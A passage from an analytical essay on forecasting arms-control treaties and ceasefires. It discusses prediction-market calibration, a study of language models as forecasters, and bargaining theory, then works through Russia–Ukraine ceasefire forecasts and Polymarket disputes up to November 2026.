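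Le suggests that political traders with strong, opposing convictions may keep prices away from the extremes. On Kalshi, prices in trades of more than 100 contracts were further from how often the events happened than prices in single-contract trades, which is odd if large traders are better informed. The difference on Polymarket was too uncertain to rely on. The findings are descriptive, as Le says, and can't establish the cause.

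These corrections may not apply to treaty prices, because the political contracts were mostly about elections and government policy, mainly American. Calibration also varied within politics. For contracts on the Trump administration, b ranged from 0.54 to 1.64 depending on the horizon, so at some horizons prices were too extreme and the correction would move them the wrong way. Le also excluded trades below 5 cents and above 95 cents, and contracts on unlikely treaties often trade below 5 cents. It is reasonable to suspect that a 10-cent treaty contract is overpriced, but these results are too uncertain to correct its probability to exactly 2%.

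This underconfidence is the opposite of what Tetlock found in individual experts, who were overconfident. Averages tend to be more moderate than the opinions behind them, and market prices can be as well. If prices in the intelligence community's market were also too moderate, the Good Judgment Project could have beaten it partly by stating similar opinions with more confidence. The published margin doesn't show how much of its advantage came from this and how much from better judgment.

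### AI forecasters

Language models are now cheap enough to use on thousands of forecasting questions, so the practical question is whether they add anything to forecasts from crowds or markets. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested four models on 4,974 yes-or-no questions that had already resolved. The questions came from Polymarket, the play-money market Manifold, forecasting platforms such as INFER, and data series on the economy, the weather and armed conflict. Each question came with an existing forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model.

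The best language model was clearly worse than the existing forecasts, which the researchers had corrected for past calibration errors. Its Brier score was about 0.095, about 25% higher than the existing forecasts' 0.076. Combining the two sources still lowered the score to about 0.073, which is 3.35% below that of the existing forecasts alone (95% interval 1.8 to 4.9%).

A worse forecaster can improve a better one if it disagrees in the right places. With an existing forecast g and a model forecast f, the simplest combination is

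h = g + λ(f − g)

where λ determines how far to move towards the model. If a crowd says 30%, a model says 10% and λ is 0.2, the combined forecast is 26%. The best value of λ depends on whether the model tends to be lower than the crowd when the crowd is too high, and higher when the crowd is too low. If the disagreements are unrelated to the crowd's errors, the best λ is zero, however large the disagreements are. Tiwari and colleagues estimated the weights from questions that had already resolved at the time of each forecast, and used separate weights for each source.

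The models contributed most where few people had traded or forecast. This is encouraging for treaties, since a question about an obscure negotiation may attract only a few dozen people. Giving the models the existing forecast before they made their own cut the possible gain from combining the two by about half, presumably because the models partly copied it.

These results probably understate what AI forecasters can do in 2026. The four models came from the gpt-oss and Llama families, released in 2024 and 2025, and had no access to news or web search. Tiwari and colleagues cite earlier work that found search improves such forecasts. Without it, a model can draw on how often ceasefires fail but has no information about a delegation that walked out this morning, which is a serious handicap on diplomatic questions. However, adding search to a test on past questions makes it easier for the answer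 to leak in, as the Israel–Iran ceasefire example showed. Tiwari and colleagues required each model's training data to end at least 31 days before the forecast date, but they acknowledge that this can't rule out leaks.

Tiwari and colleagues' main results combine politics with share prices, weather and other subjects. They are evidence that a model can help a small crowd of forecasters, but only indirect evidence about treaties. A gain of about 3% is also too small to detect in any plausible set of treaty questions, so a ministry using such a system would have to rely on results from other subjects.

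### What carries over to treaties

The best reason to expect these results to carry over is that forecasting skill seems fairly general. AI Impacts describes an analysis of the Good Judgment Project in which people who were accurate on questions about one region also tended to be accurate on others. The same was true across question formats and across shorter and longer questions. Someone with a good record on elections and sanctions is therefore a sensible choice to forecast next month's ratification vote, even without a record on such votes.

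The forecast horizon is a much bigger obstacle. Ten years is 48 times the tournament's average horizon of 76 days, and even the tournament's longer forecasts covered only months. Many of the governments that would have to sign a treaty in ten years have not yet taken office.

The tournament's questions also differed from most treaty questions in difficulty. AI Impacts, in a blog post accompanying its review, reports that IARPA chose questions to which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. A question about the United States, Russia and China signing a strategic arms treaty within a year would have fallen outside that range, since even the generous estimate from Laplace's rule was about 2%. Forecasters did give many low probabilities during the tournament, but often when a question was about to close. In Friedman and colleagues' data, 109,240 forecasts were within five points of 0 or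 100% and came in the last two weeks before a question closed. It is easier to give a forecast of 2% when almost no time is left than a year in advance.

The rounding tests suggest that superforecasters can tell low probabilities apart on short-range questions. Markets add little to that evidence, because Le's analysis doesn't cover prices below 5 cents. The tournament's example questions are also a poor match for treaties, since none required several governments to accept binding limits and then win their legislatures' approval.

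Most political questions on the markets also resolved No, about 60% on Kalshi and 69% on Polymarket in Le's data. A forecaster who predicts change too readily will lose points on such questions and can learn to be more cautious. That caution helps with most treaty questions that close within a year, but it may be wrong for longer ones. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. If he is right, a forecaster who learned from tournament questions to favour the status quo would need to favour it less when forecasting the next decade.

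## Why the result of a negotiation is hard to see from outside

Forecasters who start from the status quo still have to work out which negotiations will change it. Each party has a limit, the worst terms it would accept. A deal is possible only if some terms are acceptable to every party, and political scientists call those terms the bargaining range. An outside observer has to estimate the limits while the parties try to hide them.

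### The bargaining range

Suppose two states are negotiating how many inspections of missile sites to allow each year. State A has a minimum it will accept, and state B has a maximum. An observer puts A's minimum at 30 and B's maximum at 32, an overlap of +2. Each estimate could be off by up to 10 in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely and the two errors independent. The true overlap could therefore be anywhere from −18 to +22, and if it is negative, no number is acceptable to both states.

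No deal is possible if the two errors together reduce the overlap by more than 2. The sum of the errors has a triangular distribution from −20 to +20, and the chance that it falls below −2 is 18² / (2 × 20²), or 40.5%. So the observer can put the chance that a deal is possible at only about 60%. The expected Brier score of that forecast is 0.241, hardly better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

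Better information helps less than one might expect. Halving both errors raises the probability that a deal is possible from 59.5% to only 68%. A leaked document showing that A's minimum was exactly 30, as estimated, would raise it only to 60%. A leak that contradicted the estimate would matter much more. For example, a minimum of 40 would cut the probability to 10%.

Governments can also fail to reach a deal that both would have accepted. If they reached 70% of such deals, the chance of agreement in the example would be about 42%, before accounting for any ratification vote.

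*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows that when war is costly, there is nearly always a bargaining range, a set of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. For example, two states might be dividing $100, with the option of fighting a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the full amount. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, if A would win with probability p and the costs of war are c_A and c_B (as shares of the prize), both sides prefer a deal to war if it gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. This assumes that neither state is risk-seeking and that they can divide the prize or compensate each other.

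A treaty that both governments would prefer to no agreement may not exist. When arms control talks fail, the two governments usually keep their weapons and don't fight, and one of them may prefer that to any treaty the other would sign. This differs from a war, where some settlement would leave both sides better off and the puzzle is why they don't find it. A forecaster of treaty negotiations also has to ask whether there is an agreement both sides would accept.

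### Why the parties hide their limits

Fearon's main explanation for failed bargaining is that governments have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. If government A would accept as few as 25 inspections and government B would allow as many as 35, both would agree to any number in between, but A wants a number near 35. Admitting that 25 is enough would invite an offer of 25, so A claims to need more. B knows that A would claim this whatever its real limit was, so B learns little from the claim.

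Fearon shows this with a model in which one state can announce what it would fight for before the other makes a demand. If the first state risks nothing by making the announcement, the other makes the same demand whatever it hears. Public statements about a treaty are often like this. Trump risked little by making his two remarks about New START's limits, so neither was strong evidence of what he would accept.

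Actions that a state would be reluctant to take if it were bluffing are better evidence of its resolve than its statements. Fearon's examples include mobilising troops, signing alliances and making public commitments that would hurt a leader at home if broken. But the actions that show resolve most convincingly also make a breakdown more likely. A delegation that walks out may have reached its limit, or it may be trying to get a better offer.

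In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders had already discounted such warnings, and their secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Meanwhile the German chancellor pretended to go along with British proposals for a mediation conference. Someone forecasting from these statements could easily have concluded that Russia was bluffing and Germany wanted a settlement.

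Asking more people doesn't help if none of them has the relevant information. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed, so an average of European forecasts would have been wrong too. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at 50% if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how far its own army had improved. Russia refused to compromise partly because its leaders thought Japan wouldn't dare to attack.

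Secrecy also makes silence hard to interpret. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that two governments are close to a deal. If governments close to a deal have a 50% chance of giving some public sign of it in a given month, and governments not close to one never do, a month without signs lowers the estimate to 11%. If the chance of a sign is only 10%, the estimate falls only to 18%.

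Even an observer who knew both limits could predict the outcome wrongly, because of what Fearon calls commitment problems. Two governments may agree on terms that suit both today and still not sign, because one expects the other to grow stronger and then break the agreement.

### What observers can see is already in the offers

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, uses Fearon's theory to argue that outsiders will find it hard to predict when a state will refuse a demand. The state making the demand takes into account everything it knows about its opponent. An opponent known to be strong gets a better offer, so its strength doesn't make it more likely to refuse. Refusals result from something the first state didn't know, and outside observers usually don't know it either. Gartzke compares this to share prices, which already reflect public news and so move only on surprises. The "error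 term" in the title is the part of an outcome that a statistical model leaves unexplained.

If the same holds for treaties, much of what commentators discuss may affect the terms of an agreement more than the chance of reaching one. For example, sanctions that weaken a government make it willing to concede more, but the other side can see this and may demand more.

Gartzke expected even the best predictions of which crises become wars to be right about as often as chance, and supported this with a worked example in which war broke out half the time. *Testing War in the Error Term* (Coletta and Gartzke 2003) corrected a mistake in that example. The states are again dividing $100, and each is equally likely to win a war. A war would cost A $20 and B some amount between $0 and $50 that A doesn't know. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or goes to war.

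In the original version, A demanded $75, which a B with average costs would just accept, so B refused half the time. But A would do better to demand $65. B then refuses only if war would cost it less than $15, which happens 30% of the time, and A's expected gain rises from $52.50 to $54.50. If A's cost of war is a and B's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to C, the chance of war is

1/2 − a / (2C)

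as long as a is no larger than C. When war would cost A only $5, A demands more and the chance of war is 45%.

This correction matters for forecasting because an observer who knows A's costs can tell a 30% risk from a 45% risk, even though only B knows whether it will refuse. That distinction is useful even if no individual war is predictable. However, Coletta and Gartzke warn that researchers would struggle to measure such costs in practice.

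Gartzke also accepts that observers can often predict peace, because most pairs of states have no reason to fight or no means to. The equivalent for treaties would be identifying negotiations that have almost no chance of success. He thinks the risk of war also varies with how well states can signal their intentions. An observer who knew something the parties didn't could predict more, but Gartzke doubts researchers will often learn what governments could not.

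Information from inside one delegation could also be valuable because, in the model, B knows whether it will accept A's demand as soon as it hears it. A source close to B's leader might therefore be more useful to a forecaster than any amount of analysis of the two countries.

The argument also depends on leaders being rational. If they are regularly too optimistic about getting their way, an observer can allow for that and forecast better than they do. The argument concerns wars that follow a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, whereas treaty negotiators can return with another offer. It gives good reason to distrust confident forecasts of close negotiations, but it doesn't prove that treaty forecasts can't beat a base rate.

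### Approval at home

So far we have treated each state as having a single limit, but governments also have to satisfy people at home. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) calls this a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with each other and with their own parties, ministries and interest groups. He cites a remark that a negotiation between two parties usually requires three agreements, one across the table and one on each side of it. Putnam stresses that approval at home can be informal and doesn't have to be a formal vote.

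Putnam's main case is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy by 1% of national output, and the United States promised to remove controls on domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. In public, Chancellor Helmut Schmidt resisted the stimulus to the end. Only his closest advisers suspected that he privately favoured it and needed foreign pressure to overcome opposition at home. American officials also sometimes invited foreign negotiators to press Washington harder on oil imports. A forecaster who believed the public positions would have underestimated the chance of a deal.

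Governments carried out nearly all of the Bonn pledges, but not always on time. In April 1979, President Carter decided to remove oil price controls gradually, finishing in October 1981, which was after the summit's deadline. A forecast that he would keep his promise could have been broadly right but wrong about the timing.

Every additional actor with a veto can narrow the range of terms a country can accept, because the strictest one sets the limit. If five bodies each have a 90% chance of approving an agreement and decide independently, all five approve it 59% of the time, and ten bodies all approve it 35% of the time. The true chance is usually higher, since the same party may control several bodies and negotiators avoid terms they expect a legislature to reject. Known opposition, such as that in the US Congress to the Iran nuclear deal, therefore affects the text as well as the chance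 of approval. Where one leader can decide alone, the outcome depends more on what that person privately wants.

A change of leader can change a country's limit overnight. If each of two leaders has a 10% chance of leaving office in any year, there is an 81% chance that both will still be in office after one year, but only a 12% chance after ten. So even knowing exactly what today's leaders would accept is of limited use in a ten-year forecast.

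### Ripe moments

Diplomats often explain the timing of an agreement by saying that the conflict was "ripe". Zartman (2000), in *Ripeness*, defines a conflict as ripe when both sides believe they are stuck in a painful deadlock they can't escape by escalating, and both think a negotiated way out is possible. He calls the deadlock a mutually hurting stalemate. Both beliefs are necessary for serious talks to begin, but they don't guarantee that talks will begin, let alone succeed.

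One of Zartman's examples is the agreement under which Cuban troops left Angola and South African troops left Namibia. Chester Crocker, the American mediator, wrote in a 1992 memoir that the situation "ripened" in the second half of 1987. Heavy fighting in southern Angola from November 1987 to May 1988 ended in a draw, and talks followed. But Crocker already knew the outcome when his memoir was published. If people call a conflict ripe only after talks have succeeded, the idea is useless for forecasting.

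Zartman replies that researchers can look for ripeness without knowing the outcome. They can check whether leaders say they can't go on, whether casualties and costs are high, and whether each side thinks the other would return a concession. Yet he also says that only the parties' perceptions count, and that a stalemate exists if they perceive one, however flimsy the evidence. The E-International Relations essay *Does Successful Diplomacy Rely on ‘Ripe Moments’?* has the same tension. It claims that observers can clearly identify the right time, but also that objective signs never make a moment ripe by themselves.

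Fearon's argument also applies to ripeness. A leader who admits that a war has become unbearable invites harsher demands, so leaders have reason to avoid the statements that would best reveal ripeness. According to GSDRC, a research service on governance and conflict, critics also complain that ripeness theory focuses on individual leaders and neglects politics. A revised version, readiness theory, examines how willing each faction is to negotiate. That seems an improvement, but it means forecasters must estimate more hidden attitudes.

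Zartman concedes that his theory can't predict when a ripe moment will appear. It may be more useful for spotting moments that aren't ripe. If one side openly expects to win within months, a forecaster has good reason to give serious talks a low probability. To test the theory's value beyond this, researchers would have to record in advance which conflicts looked ripe and count how many led to negotiations.

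### Experiments on eight conflicts

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, two forecasting researchers, tested whether experts could predict how conflicts turn out in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2004). Participants read descriptions of obscure or disguised real conflicts and chose which of three to six possible decisions the parties had made. The eight conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a protest by artists. Only one, a dispute over water, was between states.

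Experts in conflict, forecasting or the subject of the dispute got 32% of their forecasts right without any formal method. Students got 29% right, and choosing at random would have got 28%. People the researchers surveyed at talks had expected the experts to get 45% right. Experts with at least five years' experience of conflict management did slightly worse than those with less (29% against 36%).

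Other methods did better. In *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), experts listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar each was, and matched its outcome to one of the options. An administrator then turned their answers into a forecast. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) tested forecasts by game theorists and "simulated interaction", in which students played the parties and their decision became the forecast.

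| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 28% |
| Game theorists | 31% |
| Experts, unaided | 32% |
| Experts, structured analogies | 46% |
| Students, simulated interaction | 62% |

Experts who could think of at least two analogies, and had direct experience of the closest one, were right 60% of the time. They may have been better informed or had easier conflicts to forecast. Still, the result suggests a reference class is more useful when forecasters can name real cases. Green and Armstrong asked students to imagine 100 similar situations and say how often each decision would occur. These students were right 33% of the time, the same as students who just picked the most likely decision.

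Role-playing may work because it is hard to think through a long series of moves and reactions in one's head. But it can't reveal a limit that the real parties kept secret, because the players know only what is in their instructions. When the conflict is a past one, whoever writes those instructions may include the facts that turned out to matter.

The unaided experts made 106 forecasts, but these covered only eight conflicts, and their accuracy ranged from 0% on a telecoms takeover to 73% on the nurses' dispute. Treating the eight conflicts as the sample gives a rough 95% interval of −12 to +20 percentage points for the experts' advantage over chance, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful advantage. On the water dispute, the conflict closest to diplomacy, experts got four of eight forecasts right (50%), compared with 33% expected by chance.

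In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002), Armstrong defended an earlier study by Green that used six situations. Role-playing remained much more accurate than game theory whichever situation he left out, and it helped as much with easy conflicts as with hard ones. Game theory did better in the one situation that didn't simulate interaction between groups. Armstrong worked closely with Green and was not a neutral judge, but he suggested that someone more sympathetic to game theory repeat the experiments.

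The task was also easier than forecasting a treaty in two ways. Participants chose from a short list that included the right answer, and they didn't have to say when anything would happen. The percentage of correct choices also doesn't show whether the forecasters' probabilities were calibrated. The 62% is a reason to try role-playing before a negotiation, but not an estimate of how often role-playing would correctly predict a treaty.

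### Bueno de Mesquita's models

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has made much stronger claims for game theory. His forecasting models start with experts' estimates of what each participant wants, how much influence it has and how much it cares about the issue. The models then simulate rounds of pressure and concessions until positions settle.

A simplified version of the first step shows how much the result depends on the estimates. Four actors are placed on a scale from 0 (no inspections) to 100 (full inspections), and each one's weight is its influence multiplied by how much it cares. The military is at 20 with a weight of 48, the legislature at 30 with 72, the president at 70 with 50 and the foreign ministry at 80 with 36. The weighted median, the position where the weights added up from the low end reach half the total, is 30. If the legislature cares less than the expert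 thought and its weight is 32, the median moves to 70.

The models are usually said to be right about 90% of the time, a figure that Bueno de Mesquita attributes to a CIA evaluation. Critics object that his commercial software is proprietary and therefore hard for outsiders to check. The experts' estimates may also contain much of the answer already, so a fair test would compare the model's forecast with the same experts' predictions without it.

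Bueno de Mesquita's early theory held that war can be rational when both sides expect to gain more from fighting than from staying at peace. Fearon objects that this doesn't explain why they fail to find a bargain that both would prefer to war. His objection weakens the theory as an explanation of war, but it doesn't show how accurate the later forecasting models are.

A 90% success rate also means little unless we know which questions the models were tested on. It would be impressive if each question offered several equally plausible policies, but not if the questions were about rare treaties, where always answering No can do as well.

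## Forecasting whether and when: the Russia–Ukraine ceasefire, 2022–2026

Since March 2022, forecasters on several platforms have estimated the chance of a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine, using many definitions of a ceasefire. No agreement came for most of that time, but in May 2026 two Polymarket contracts paid out on a three-day truce. The data that Fan and colleagues collected on other conflicts help in interpreting this record because they separate the question of whether an event will happen from the question of when, which the price of a single contract combines.

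### Talks are easier to foresee than ceasefires

Fan and colleagues started with 3,686 Polymarket markets on geopolitical conflicts and kept unscheduled events that happened and that a single report could confirm. For each event, an AI agent searched the web at least twice for the first report that satisfied the market's rules. The researchers dropped an event if the report times still differed by more than six hours or conflicted with the market, which left 208 events.

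One day before the first report, the median price was 0.97 for the 61 talks, meetings and calls and 0.76 for the 18 sanctions and diplomatic measures. It was only 0.32 for the 49 military strikes and the 22 ceasefires, so traders had about as little warning of ceasefires as of strikes. Governments often announce meetings in advance, but a ceasefire can depend on one leader's consent until the last hour.

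Part of the gap could come from the contracts' deadlines. A day before the event, the median price was 0.10 on contracts that expired within a day of it and 0.78 on contracts with at least 90 days left. After adjusting for deadline, trading volume and contract age, contracts on talks still traded 0.37 above contracts on strikes (95% interval 0.24 to 0.48). There is no such figure for ceasefires, and the sample of 22 is small. The sample also leaves out talks that traders expected but that never took place.

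The talks of November 2026 show how late traders can become confident. On 21 October, Polymarket traders put the chance of Russia and Ukraine holding peace talks by the end of the year at 64%, up from 37% a day earlier, after President Putin met an American envoy (Mann, 2026, *Ukraine Peace Talk Odds Jump to 64%*). The price reached 90% on 2 November (Martinez, 2026, *Ukraine Peace Talk Odds Hit 90%*), and that evening the American envoy Steve Witkoff announced a meeting in Abu Dhabi. Two days before the meeting, the price of talks by the end of November was 96.6%, according to an article from The Rio Times' automated newsroom (*Ukraine Peace Talks Odds Reach 97%*, 2026). A contract on Ukraine signing a peace deal by the end of the year stood at 7.5%.

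### Splitting the forecast

To separate the two questions, Fan and colleagues read all the prices on a deadline ladder as one forecast of the event's date. If F(d) is the probability that the event happens by deadline d, then

F(d) = π · G(d)

Here π is the price of the latest deadline, the chance that the event happens by then. G(d) is the chance that it happens by d, given that it happens by the latest deadline.

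The log score splits in the same way, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. A week before the American strike on Iran, the prices were 0.75 for a strike by the end of the year and 0.20 for one by the end of February. Traders therefore gave a 27% chance (0.20/0.75) that a strike, if it came that year, would come by the end of February, as it did. In base-2 logarithms, the penalty for the 20% forecast is 2.3 bits, of which 0.4 come from doubt about whether there would be a strike and 1.9 from doubt about the date.

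The researchers applied this split to 282 ladders over 12,573 combinations of ladder and day, including ladders on events that never happened. Prices gave 0.25 bits more information than the base rate about whether the event would happen. They gave only 0.04 bits more about when it would happen than a forecast that spread the same total probability over the remaining days at a constant daily chance. Timing made up about one eighth of the information. The margin of error for the timing gain includes zero, and the 338 ladders in the full data concern only 45 separate storylines.

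Almost all of the timing information came from days on which traders already gave the event at least a 50% chance. When π was below 20%, the dates implied by the ladder were less accurate than those from assuming a constant daily chance. This suggests that market prices are a poor guide to the likely date of an improbable treaty.

Traders often got the dates wrong, even for events they expected. The predicted date here is the first deadline that the market priced at 0.5 or higher one day before the event. For the 42 events with such a deadline, the predicted date was a median of 18 days too late, and it was within three days of the event for only 11. Traders also expected some events too early. Of 180 contracts that expired in the 90 days before an event, 35 had closed at 0.5 or higher on at least one day.

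Someone inside a delegation might know the date, and a few accounts seem to be skilled at timing. But adding data on recent purchases by skilled, large or new accounts to current prices did not improve predictions of an event within one or three days. Using the whole ladder of contracts helped a little. When warnings were set to catch half of the events in the next seven days, those from the ladder were right 26.5% of the time, compared with 21.1% for those from a single contract.

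### Four years of forecasts for Ukraine

Russian and Ukrainian delegations began meeting within days of the February 2022 invasion. Metaculus' *Will there be a bilateral cease-fire or peace agreement* (2022) opened on 2 March and covered any agreement reached before 2023. More than 900 people took part, and their forecast was 1% when the question resolved No.

The forecasters had been less certain before they reached that final 1%. Metaculus gives the community's forecast a baseline score of 32.5, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The score is logarithmic and averaged over time, so someone who had said about 37% throughout would have scored roughly the same. *Russian invasion of Ukraine* reports the forecasts of a smaller, more sceptical panel, whose median for a full ceasefire before 2023 was 21% and whose highest was 30%.

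Metaculus also separated whether there would be an agreement from when it would take effect. Its *If there is a bilateral cease-fire or peace agreement* (2022) opened in mid-March and asked for the date on which any 2022 agreement would take effect. No agreement came, so there was no date to score the 258 forecasters against, which is a drawback of questions about timing alone.

Other questions through 2025 ended the same way:

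- Good Judgment Open's *When will Russia and Ukraine sign or announce an agreement* closed as "Not before 1 December 2022".
- A Metaculus question for 2024, copied in *[ACX 2024] Will there be a bilateral cease-fire or peace agreement*, resolved No.
- A version that Good Judgment Open ran in 2025 closed as "Not before 20 July 2025".

By early November 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 97.2% chance that no ceasefire would take effect before 2026.

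Forecasts of the date can also become outdated without anyone noticing. On 3 October 2025, Metaculus' *When will there be a bilateral ceasefire or peace agreement* (2023) showed a median of 19 March 2026, with a quarter of the probability on dates before 21 September 2025, which had already passed. Removing that quarter and rescaling the rest would have moved the median to about the summer of 2026.

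### Was 77% a bad forecast?

Polymarket traders were far more hopeful in early 2025. The price of a contract on a ceasefire that year peaked at 77% on 11 March, according to the Ukrainian news site OBOZ.UA's *Шансы почти нулевые* (2025). Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire that day, but Russia did not. The price was 14% in late November and 1% on 22 December, and Orrery's *Russia x Ukraine ceasefire in 2025?* shows it at zero when the contract ended.

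An event with a true chance of 77% fails to happen 23% of the time, so the traders may just have been unlucky. If another forecaster had said 30% in March, the absence of a ceasefire would favour that forecaster by a factor of 0.70/0.23, or about three, which is only weak evidence against the 77%.

The later fall in the price adds less evidence than it seems to. A 77% chance spread evenly over the 295 days left in the year is about 14% per month. Even if a trader never revised that monthly chance, their estimate for the rest of the year would have fallen to 14% by the end of November and about 4% by 22 December, because little time was left. OBOZ.UA attributes the fall to shaken confidence in President Trump's ability to stop the war. The size of the fall doesn't establish that, though it may be right, since the price also reacted to news such as a new peace plan.

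The information available to traders in March is a better reason to call the forecast too high. A ceasefire needed both governments to consent, and only Ukraine had. Ukraine risked little by agreeing if it expected Russia to refuse, and traders could learn nothing from its agreement about the least Russia would accept. Even a trader who was sure of Ukraine's consent needed strong evidence that Russia would also agree before forecasting 77%.

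Evidence that a ceasefire nearly happened could still change this kind of judgement. In an interview published in November 2026, President Lukashenko of Belarus claimed that Russia, Ukraine and the United States had agreed to a demilitarised zone and a halt along the front line. According to Soha's *Tổng thống Ukraine đã phá vỡ một thỏa thuận "béo bở"* (2026), he blamed the plan's collapse on an alleged drone attack on Putin's residence on 29 December 2025. If he was right, Polymarket's 9% chance of a ceasefire by the end of January, shown a week before the alleged attack, may have been too low. But Lukashenko is Putin's ally, and Russia and Ukraine were still publicly divided over Donbas at the time, so his account is weak evidence.

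### The truce of 9–11 May 2026

On 2 May 2026, traders gave a ceasefire by the end of the month a 6% chance, according to Orrery's *Russia x Ukraine ceasefire by May 31, 2026?* (2026). Early on 8 May, that contract stood at 3.4%, and a similar one for the end of 2026 stood at 28%. Trump then announced a three-day truce from 9 to 11 May. *Ставки на войну в Украине показали неожиданный результат* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site Telegraf, reports that both contracts jumped within hours and resolved to Yes. The end-of-2026 contract had neared 99%, according to Focus' *Polymarket оцінив шанси припинення вогню в Україні у 2026 році*.

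Some users disputed the result. On Polymarket, anyone can challenge a proposed outcome, and holders of the UMA cryptocurrency token vote on disputes. The challenge failed, and Polymarket said that credible sources had confirmed a mutual agreement to halt the fighting.

The written rules support both sides. Struct's copy of them required a publicly announced and mutually agreed general pause in the conflict. They set no minimum length, and an agreement counted even before the ceasefire began. The result was therefore valid even though fighting continued at the front, as Kot (2026) reports in *Прекращение огня в 2026 году*. The best argument for No is that the rules excluded humanitarian pauses, and Focus reports that the Kremlin had given humanitarian reasons for its holiday truce. Telegraf also thought that the two governments' statements didn't fully meet the original conditions, and suspected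 that Trump's announcement had been enough for Polymarket.

The decision affected forecasters' scores more than their understanding of the war did. A forecast of 3.4% has a Brier score of 0.93 if the answer is Yes and 0.001 if it is No. A trader who bet on No because they expected no lasting ceasefire lost the bet, even though they were right that none would last.

The same truce would not have counted on other platforms. Good Judgment Open's questions from 2022 and 2025 excluded time-limited agreements, giving a 72-hour ceasefire as an example. The 2024 Metaculus question required a ceasefire to last 30 days. A question that Good Judgment Open ran for *The Economist* in 2025 depended on the length agreed at the start, so a 15-day ceasefire extended by another 15 days would not have counted, but a longer one could have counted even if it soon collapsed.

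Traders have had similar disputes about Iran. Minfin's *Спір на $77млн* (2026), which mostly presents the case for a Yes resolution, reports that in April 2026 the price of a contract on extending the US–Iran ceasefire stayed below 1% even after Trump, Pakistan's prime minister and the UN secretary-general had all announced or welcomed an extension. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes how a market stalled in June over whether an interim agreement was a "permanent" peace deal. Prices on such contracts partly reflect how traders expect other people to interpret the rules.

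### Why later contracts traded far apart

Another set of Polymarket contracts has much stricter rules. According to Struct, a ceasefire must take effect by the deadline and then last at least ten calendar days. Reports from the field take precedence over official statements, and isolated violations don't end a ceasefire. The examples in the rules are the Israel–Hezbollah ceasefire of November 2024, which would qualify, and the Israel–Hamas pause of November 2023, which would not because it lasted about seven days.

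A looser set asks only for a ceasefire agreement, and a truce or humanitarian pause can count under some conditions. Its prices appear on the Hindi version of Polymarket's market page. In May 2026, the two sets compared as follows:

| Deadline in 2026 | Ceasefire agreement | Ceasefire lasting ten days |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May | 3% | 2% |
| 30 June | 12% | 8% |
| 31 October | 38% | 24% |
| 31 December | 51% | 35% |

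A ceasefire that lasts ten days should nearly always count as an agreement too, so dividing the price of the ten-day ceasefire contract by the price of the agreement contract gives a rough chance that an agreement would last ten days. For the end-of-year contracts, that chance is 35/51, or 69%. It is rough because few people had traded these contracts and the prices may not come from the same moment.

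Forecasters who considered longer periods doubted that a ceasefire would last. In December 2025, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *If a bilateral ceasefire or peace agreement in the Russo-Ukraine conflict* gave a 68% chance that any 2025 ceasefire would last less than 30 days. By that estimate, a ceasefire of at least 30 days was about a third as likely as a ceasefire of any length.

Contracts with identical titles can have different rules. Orrery also lists a contract called "Russia x Ukraine ceasefire by May 31, 2026?", apparently the ten-day version, that settled as No. The original contract with that title and deadline had settled as Yes.

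### Reading the ladder of 5 November 2026

Five days before the Abu Dhabi talks, Polymarket priced a ceasefire at 9.5% by the end of 2026, 17.5% by the end of March 2027 and 44% by the end of 2027, according to The Rio Times' *Ukraine Ceasefire Odds Fall to 44%* (2026). If a ceasefire comes by the end of 2027, these prices imply a 22% chance (9.5/44) that it comes by the end of 2026. The table compares the prices with a constant daily chance of a ceasefire that also gives 44% by the end of 2027.

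| Period | Chance of a ceasefire | Share of the 44% | Share under a constant daily chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November to 31 December 2026 | 9.5% | 22% | 17% |
| January to March 2027 | 8% | 18% | 25% |
| April to December 2027 | 26.5% | 60% | 59% |

Traders put slightly more weight on the weeks around the talks and slightly less on the following winter. Otherwise, the ladder shows that they had almost no view about timing. As with the strike on Iran, the price for the nearest deadline is misleading on its own, because traders thought a ceasefire within 14 months was almost as likely as not.

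The small differences are too uncertain to interpret. The last trade in the end-of-2027 contract was near 38%, and using that figure instead of 44% raises the 22% to 25%. The contract had fallen about nine points in a day, and The Rio Times found no event to explain the drop. Only about $27,000 had been traded in it over the previous 24 hours.

Fan and colleagues derive near-term warnings from a ladder of contracts with successive deadlines by assuming a constant daily chance between deadlines. Here, their method gives about a 1.2% chance of a ceasefire within seven days, a period that included the talks. A separate contract on a ceasefire agreement by the end of 2027 traded near 70%. If that contract used the looser rules described above and the 44% contract required a ceasefire to last ten days, the two prices imply about a 63% chance that an agreement would last that long.

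### Abu Dhabi and after

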